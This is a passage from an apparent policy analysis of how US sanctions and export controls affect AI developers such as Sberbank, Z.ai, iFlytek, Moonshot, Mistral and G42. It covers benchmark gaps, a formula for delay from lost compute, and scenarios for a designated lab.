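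The models use foreign research that remained available despite the sanctions. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra combines a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek introduced with Gated DeltaNet, a technique published by researchers at MIT and Nvidia. The bank's instructions for running the model direct users to GitHub for changes to two open-source programs, even though GitHub bars blocked parties.

Sberbank's weights have also stayed on an American platform, Hugging Face, which was still hosting Sber's *GigaChat 3.5* collection in August 2026 under an account called "ai-sage". Hugging Face appears not to have explained why. It may regard weights as exempt information, or it may not have connected the account with the bank. The second explanation would leave it legally exposed, because hosting an account looks like a service to a blocked party. Either way, American platforms do not always cut off a blocked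 developer as completely as the law seems to require. Moonshot or DeepSeek could hardly count on the same treatment, because their accounts are famous, whereas GigaChat 3.5 Ultra had only about 1,300 downloads in a month.

Most of the evidence on quality comes from Sberbank's own tests. In July the bank reported an average score of 60.1 across 15 tests for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, released seven months earlier. Several of the tests were in Russian, which favours a Russian model. On a test of fixing real software faults, GigaChat scored 42.6 percent to DeepSeek's 44.8. On Terminal-Bench 2, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, it scored 13.5 percent to DeepSeek's 29.2. The bank did not include DeepSeek's newer V4 in this comparison of finished models.

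The bank's claims for GigaChat 4 are stronger. In a press release, Sber (2026) reports a score of 86 for conversation in Russian, against 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 73 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It also claims that GigaChat 4 beats GLM-5.3 at programming and matches DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at long tasks that require tools. But Sber tested it only against open-weight models, so the results don't directly compare it with American frontier models. Sber lists the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models it tested but gives no score for it. Outsiders have had only days to check these claims.

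Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) describes a test by professors at the Moscow institute, which is outside the bank. They wrote 500 new multiple-choice questions on computer science, and GigaChat answered 76.9 percent correctly. Without other models' scores on the same questions, the result doesn't show how far GigaChat was behind them.

Gref's own estimate of the gap has barely changed. In June 2026 he put Russia six to eight months behind China, and China about half a year behind the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *Греф рассказал о темпах развития ИИ в России* (2026). In September he put the gap with China at about six months and said he feared it would persist. Realnoe Vremya's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) quotes him giving only one reason, that Chinese companies have practically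 no limits on their computing power, although Chinese labs do face such limits. Added together, his figures put Sberbank about a year behind the American leaders.

He argues that the developer who can run the most experiments at once wins. Sberbank ran 1,500 experiments for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, more than twice as many as before, and an executive quoted by Sber (2026) said it was built with "fundamentally fewer resources". This is consistent with Sberbank being short of chips but still having enough to run many experiments.

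Gref's explanation conveniently spares his own managers, and money is probably also part of the reason. A manager at Yandex, Russia's other large AI developer, said that investment in Western models is 20 to 30 times what his company spends on its own models, according to ProKazan's *Сбер и Яндекс заявили об отставании российского ИИ от китайского на полгода* (2026).

### Z.ai after its listing

BIS put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's research helped modernise China's military. The company said the decision had no factual basis. It has since raised more money, some of it from state investors, and it went public in Hong Kong within a year. It kept its access to American banks and stock-market investors.

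Z.ai also kept releasing models. It published GLM-4.5, with 355 billion parameters, in July 2025 and two updates by the end of the year. GLM-5, about twice as large, came out in February 2026. By September 2026, GLM-5.3 was near the top of the open-weight models, along with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Moonshot was not on the list, so comparing Z.ai with Moonshot is a reasonable way to judge how much the listing harmed Z.ai. Z.ai apparently has not fallen behind, as it should have if the harm had been serious. But the United States already barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to any Chinese company, so the listing took away less than it might have. Z.ai mainly lost access to the weaker chips, such as the H20, that Nvidia could still sell to unlisted Chinese buyers at various times.

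The listing also did not stop Z.ai from renting chips abroad. Z.ai reportedly postponed new models after BIS restricted such rentals in November, which suggests that it had relied on foreign hardware for some of its frontier work. If so, its record since January 2025 is partly due to a source of computing power that a designated lab would find much harder to use.

The listing also did not restrict Z.ai's foreign sales. A lab under blocking sanctions would have to find chips and customers elsewhere at the same time, which Z.ai has not had to do.

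### iFlytek's move to Chinese hardware

iFlytek has been on the Entity List for much longer. BIS added it in October 2019, along with several surveillance companies, over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The boom in large language models was then still three years away.

iFlytek kept using American hardware after the listing. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that the company was renting access to Nvidia A100s, which it could not buy. That October iFlytek and Huawei announced a joint computing platform built on Ascend chips, and iFlytek now claims to train its Spark models entirely on Huawei's hardware. The change came four years after the listing but one year after Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips to all of China, so the wider restrictions seem to have had more to do with it than the listing.

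The company's annual revenue rose from about 10 billion yuan in 2019 to about 23 billion in 2024, much of it from Chinese schools, hospitals and government offices. Most of its customers were already in China before the listing, so its experience is weak evidence of how US restrictions would affect a lab such as MiniMax that earns most of its revenue abroad.

iFlytek is also weak evidence that a developer can stay at the frontier on Chinese chips. Its models get much less attention than those of DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, and Sberbank did not include any of them in its comparison with leading open models. Huawei's hardware may have held iFlytek back, but so may its concentration on products for schools and hospitals, which don't need a frontier model.

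### How a blocked Chinese lab would differ

The last column of the table describes a lab that OFAC has blocked but BIS has not listed.

| | Sberbank | Z.ai | iFlytek | Blocked Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can Americans do business with it? | No, with few exceptions | Yes, apart from controlled exports | Yes, apart from controlled exports | No, with few exceptions |
| Can it use dollars normally? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
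| Can it buy AI chips made in its own country? | No competitive ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What pays for its research? | A large bank's profits | Mainly investors | Mainly sales in China | Investors or a wealthy owner |

Sberbank's chip shortage probably makes blocking look more damaging than it would be in China. Washington does not appear to have blocked Yandex, yet ProKazan reports that Yandex complains of the same shortage of computing power, and Gref says that buying graphics cards has become harder for both companies. If Yandex has the same problem without being blocked, export controls and Russia's lack of a modern chip industry probably explain more of it than Sberbank's designation does. The comparison is imperfect because sanctions on Russian banks make foreign purchases harder for every company in the country.

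In other respects Sberbank had an easier time than a blocked lab would. It holds almost a third of the Russian banking system's assets, and the state owns just over half of it. Its profits fell by almost 80 percent in 2022, but Belevtsev said its spending on technology stayed high. An analyst quoted by Reuters said the bank had "a bottomless wallet". DeepSeek could probably get through a bad year too, after its recent fundraising. But Moonshot would have to persuade investors to pay for its next model while it was losing its American customers and its listing was in doubt.

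## How far would a designation set a lab back, and which labs are most exposed?

A designation would probably set a Chinese frontier lab back by months, mainly by slowing the growth of its computing power. Moonshot looks the most exposed of the leading Chinese labs and DeepSeek the least. Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates depend on American suppliers more than any Chinese lab does, though Washington has much less reason to sanction them.

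### From lost compute to lost time

A lab that loses some of its chips falls back to a level of computing power it had already passed. The faster it was growing, the sooner it recovers. Suppose a lab's compute multiplies by g every year, and the lab suddenly loses a share f of it. If growth then continues at the old rate, the lab runs behind its former path by

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

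where ln is the natural logarithm. With f = 0.23 and g = 5, the delay is 0.16 years, or about two months.

Both inputs are uncertain. The 23 percent is an estimate of how much of China's computing power is rented abroad, and any one lab's share may be very different. Fivefold growth is close to the pace at which developers have increased the compute used to train frontier models, but a country's stock of chips grows more slowly. The forecast behind the 23 percent figure had China's total slightly less than doubling between 2026 and 2027. The table illustrates the delay in months for other values.

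| Share of compute lost | Growth of 2 times a year | 3 times a year | 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 12 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 28 | 18 | 12 |

Slower growth can do more damage than a sudden loss. If a designation left a lab with all its chips but cut its compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, its compute would grow 6.25-fold over two years instead of 25-fold. It would have reached that level about ten months earlier without the designation. If growth fell only to fourfold a year, the delay after two years would be about three months. A lab that could get no new chips would fall another month behind its old growth path every month.

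The November rule on rented chips already causes some of this delay, so a designation would add only the remainder. If the rule stops four-fifths of the rentals, a designation that ended the remaining rentals would add about two weeks, again assuming the 23 percent figure and fivefold growth. If the rule stops only a fifth, the designation would add about seven weeks.

### What Moonshot expects

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or longer if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. An unnamed source in the report said that capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next, Kimi K4, would normally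 be due around January 2027. The source now expects it around the middle of that year.

That is a delay of about six months, and the formula gives roughly the same delay if Moonshot loses half its compute and had been growing it fivefold. The agreement may be partly luck. Moonshot hasn't confirmed the estimate or said how much of its compute is abroad. A second unnamed source says American safeguards against distillation have also slowed its work.

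Z.ai's delay also has more than one cause. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources says safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and the rental rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size, and claims a new design lets GLM-5.4 match much larger models.

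### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all compute alike, but a lab divides its chips between research and serving users. Suppose a lab has 100 chips and uses 40 to serve users. If it loses 23 chips and keeps serving everyone, its research chips fall from 60 to 37, which sets it back three and a half months instead of two. But a designation would also drive away some foreign customers, reducing the lab's revenue and freeing chips for research. If the lab then needed only 20 chips for its users, it would have 57 left for research and be set back less than two weeks.

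Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that labs spend most of their research compute on experiments, and that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A lab short of chips can therefore protect its next flagship model by cancelling experiments. That flagship may come out on time, but the model after it will be weaker because the lab has tested fewer ideas.

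Labs can also do more with the chips they have by inventing better algorithms, copying other developers' methods or distilling stronger models. Epoch AI doubts that the first two favour labs with little compute, since labs with more compute can run more experiments and can also copy from those with less. Copying also takes time. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

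Distillation looks more useful. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it lets a lab reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute. If a lab's compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold saving puts it about eight months ahead, the same as tripling its supply of chips. If that guess is right, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against distillation could hurt a lab more than losing its rented chips. Moonshot has reportedly responded to those safeguards by distilling models from Google and Meta.

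The labs' current positions provide a rough check on the formula. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gap equals about 17 months, but by most measurements the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind. Chinese labs seem to have made up more than half of the difference in other ways. If those other ways stay open, a ten-month delay in compute might therefore set back the quality of a lab's models by only about five months.

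### How far behind the labs already are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models as a whole have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with American ones on hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind and V4-Pro did worse. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025. It warns that these results don't cover other skills. In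 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Estimates of how far a model trails depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about two months behind American models, while CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put it eight months behind. Both found that V4-Pro nearly matches the best models in mathematics. But on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.

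The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. However, *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also finds that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the larger estimates are probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

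Kimi K3 had equally mixed results. It beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages and other user interfaces, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the day after K3's release. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

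A lab's standing in this market can change within a few months. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Moonshot's K3 ranked third on one global index in July and ninth by mid-September, though nothing had gone wrong at the company. By late November, the index had changed its methods, and Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on it, while Moonshot's updated K3.1 Pro scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) estimates that the rental rule and the safeguards against distillation could widen the overall gap to nine months. It gives no calculation for this estimate, which doesn't include the effect of any sanctions.

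All these gaps are backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leaders were where the laggard is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, also describes a forward-looking gap, the time the laggard will need to reach the leaders' present level. The two can differ a good deal when growth slows. In the example where growth falls to 2.5 times a year, the lab is ten months behind its old path after two years, but at its new pace it needs another 18 months to reach the compute it would have had at the two-year mark.

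A lab several months behind can still sell its models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A further delay of two months may not matter to a customer who wants that work done cheaply, but it would matter more to a government that wants the most capable system for cyber operations.

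### Five labs compared

Each cell in the table gives a judgement of reach, followed by how hard the input would be to replace.

| Input | Moonshot | DeepSeek | ByteDance | Mistral | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | High / slow | Some / easy | High / slow | High / slow | High / hard |
| Investors | Some / slow | Little / easy | Little / easy | High / slow | Some / easy |
| Cloud and software | Some / easy | Some / easy | High / slow | High / slow | High / hard |
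| Chips | High / hard | Some / slow | High / slow | High / hard | High / hard |
| Published research | Little / easy | Little / easy | Little / easy | Little / easy | Little / easy |
| Staff | Some / slow | Little / easy | Some / easy | Some / slow | Some / slow |

A designation would expose several of Moonshot's weaknesses at once, because it rents chips abroad, claims to earn most of its revenue there and is about to sell shares. One of The Business Times' sources says Moonshot prefers foreign providers of computing power even for training. DeepSeek has already raised its money, and Huawei reportedly plans to give it most of its next training chips. DeepSeek's main risk is that training a frontier model on those chips may not work.

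ByteDance has the most to lose outside its AI research. Its profits can pay for that research, and it is large enough to get special treatment from Beijing and Huawei. But it owns TikTok in most of the world, and Apple would have to remove the app from its store in every country. ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture in January 2026 and kept just under 20 percent, so the 50 percent rule wouldn't block the venture. The venture would still need permission to keep licensing ByteDance's recommendation software. Blocking ByteDance would also freeze American investors' large stakes in the company, which gives Washington a reason to start with a smaller one.

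### Mistral

Mistral has never had to work around American restrictions, so it has few substitutes ready. The American venture firms Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst led its early funding rounds, and Nvidia is a shareholder. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. A designation would end the American funding, and ASML would hesitate to invest again because it has factories and customers in the United States. The French state could provide funding instead, since its investment bank, Bpifrance, already owns a stake.

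Chips would be much harder to replace. In June 2025 Mistral announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Any chips already installed would keep working after a designation, but Nvidia could not sell Mistral more, and no European company makes a competitive chip for training. Huawei is short of chips for its Chinese customers, and in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's latest Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. Unless a European cloud company defied the US government and rented Nvidia chips to Mistral, Mistral would come close to the case in which a lab's computing power stops growing and the lab falls another month behind with each month that passes.

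Mistral would keep its home market in principle. European companies can pay it in euros, which clear in Europe, and French hosts such as Scaleway could replace the American clouds that sell its models. But European banks often refuse customers even when only the United States has sanctioned them. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has described losing card payments and American online services while living in Europe, and said some European banks close sanctioned people's accounts. Mistral would probably need the French government to find it a bank.

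### G42

US sanctions could reach most of what G42 depends on, other than its money. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also oversees some of Abu Dhabi's largest state funds, so G42 could easily replace Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment. But Microsoft also provides the cloud platform on which G42 runs many of its services. Emirati banks are also unusually anxious to keep their access to dollar clearing in New York, because the dirham is pegged to the dollar.

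Even G42's own models have depended on American computers. It trained Jais, an Arabic model released in 2023, on a supercomputer in California that it had built with Cerebras, an American chip company. OFAC could freeze a machine there, which it can't do to chips in Beijing. In 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on open weights from Alibaba. G42 could still download such weights after a designation, but it would have few ways to get new chips to run them on.

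The US government hardly needs sanctions to control G42, because it can refuse export licences for the chips G42 needs. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the company to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security conditions. A designation would hurt American companies, since G42 is building a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI.

### The first days, the first six months and two years on

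Suppose OFAC designated Moonshot in mid-January 2027, just after the trade truce expires. Within days, the American banks would leave its share offering, its dollar payments would stop and Apple would remove its app. Any Americans on its staff would have to stop work. None of this would interrupt a training run on chips in China.

A training run on rented chips abroad would be at greater risk, because the provider might cut off access as soon as its lawyers or lenders objected. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot itself dropped its Indonesian contract in the same week that Washington announced the rental rule. Moonshot could preserve an unfinished run by copying its saved state, which would probably take up 30 to 45 terabytes for a model of K3's size. A fast connection could move that in less than a day, but Moonshot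 would also need enough chips elsewhere to continue the run.

Over the first six months, Moonshot's funding and computing problems would start to affect each other. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies must have a US licence by 17 February, and those still waiting for one would have little reason to keep a blocked tenant. Moonshot would have to move its listing to Shanghai or raise private money while Kimi K4 was late. Its engineers would also be adapting their software to Chinese chips, leaving fewer of them to improve the model. This is probably the period when the delay would most exceed what the lost chips alone would explain.

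After two years, Moonshot would probably have found other banks, software and customers, as Sberbank did in Russia. Its position would then depend mostly on how many chips it could get each year. If Huawei and China's memory makers expanded quickly and Moonshot got a fair share of the chips, its compute might grow almost as fast as before. If DeepSeek and ByteDance took most of the supply, Moonshot could be ten months or more behind where it would have been without the designation, and its older Nvidia chips would be wearing out.

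Open weights would limit how far Moonshot's models could fall behind. If DeepSeek or Z.ai published a better model, Moonshot could download it and build on it, trailing that rival by only the few months it needed to adapt the model. This would work as long as its rivals kept publishing their best models.
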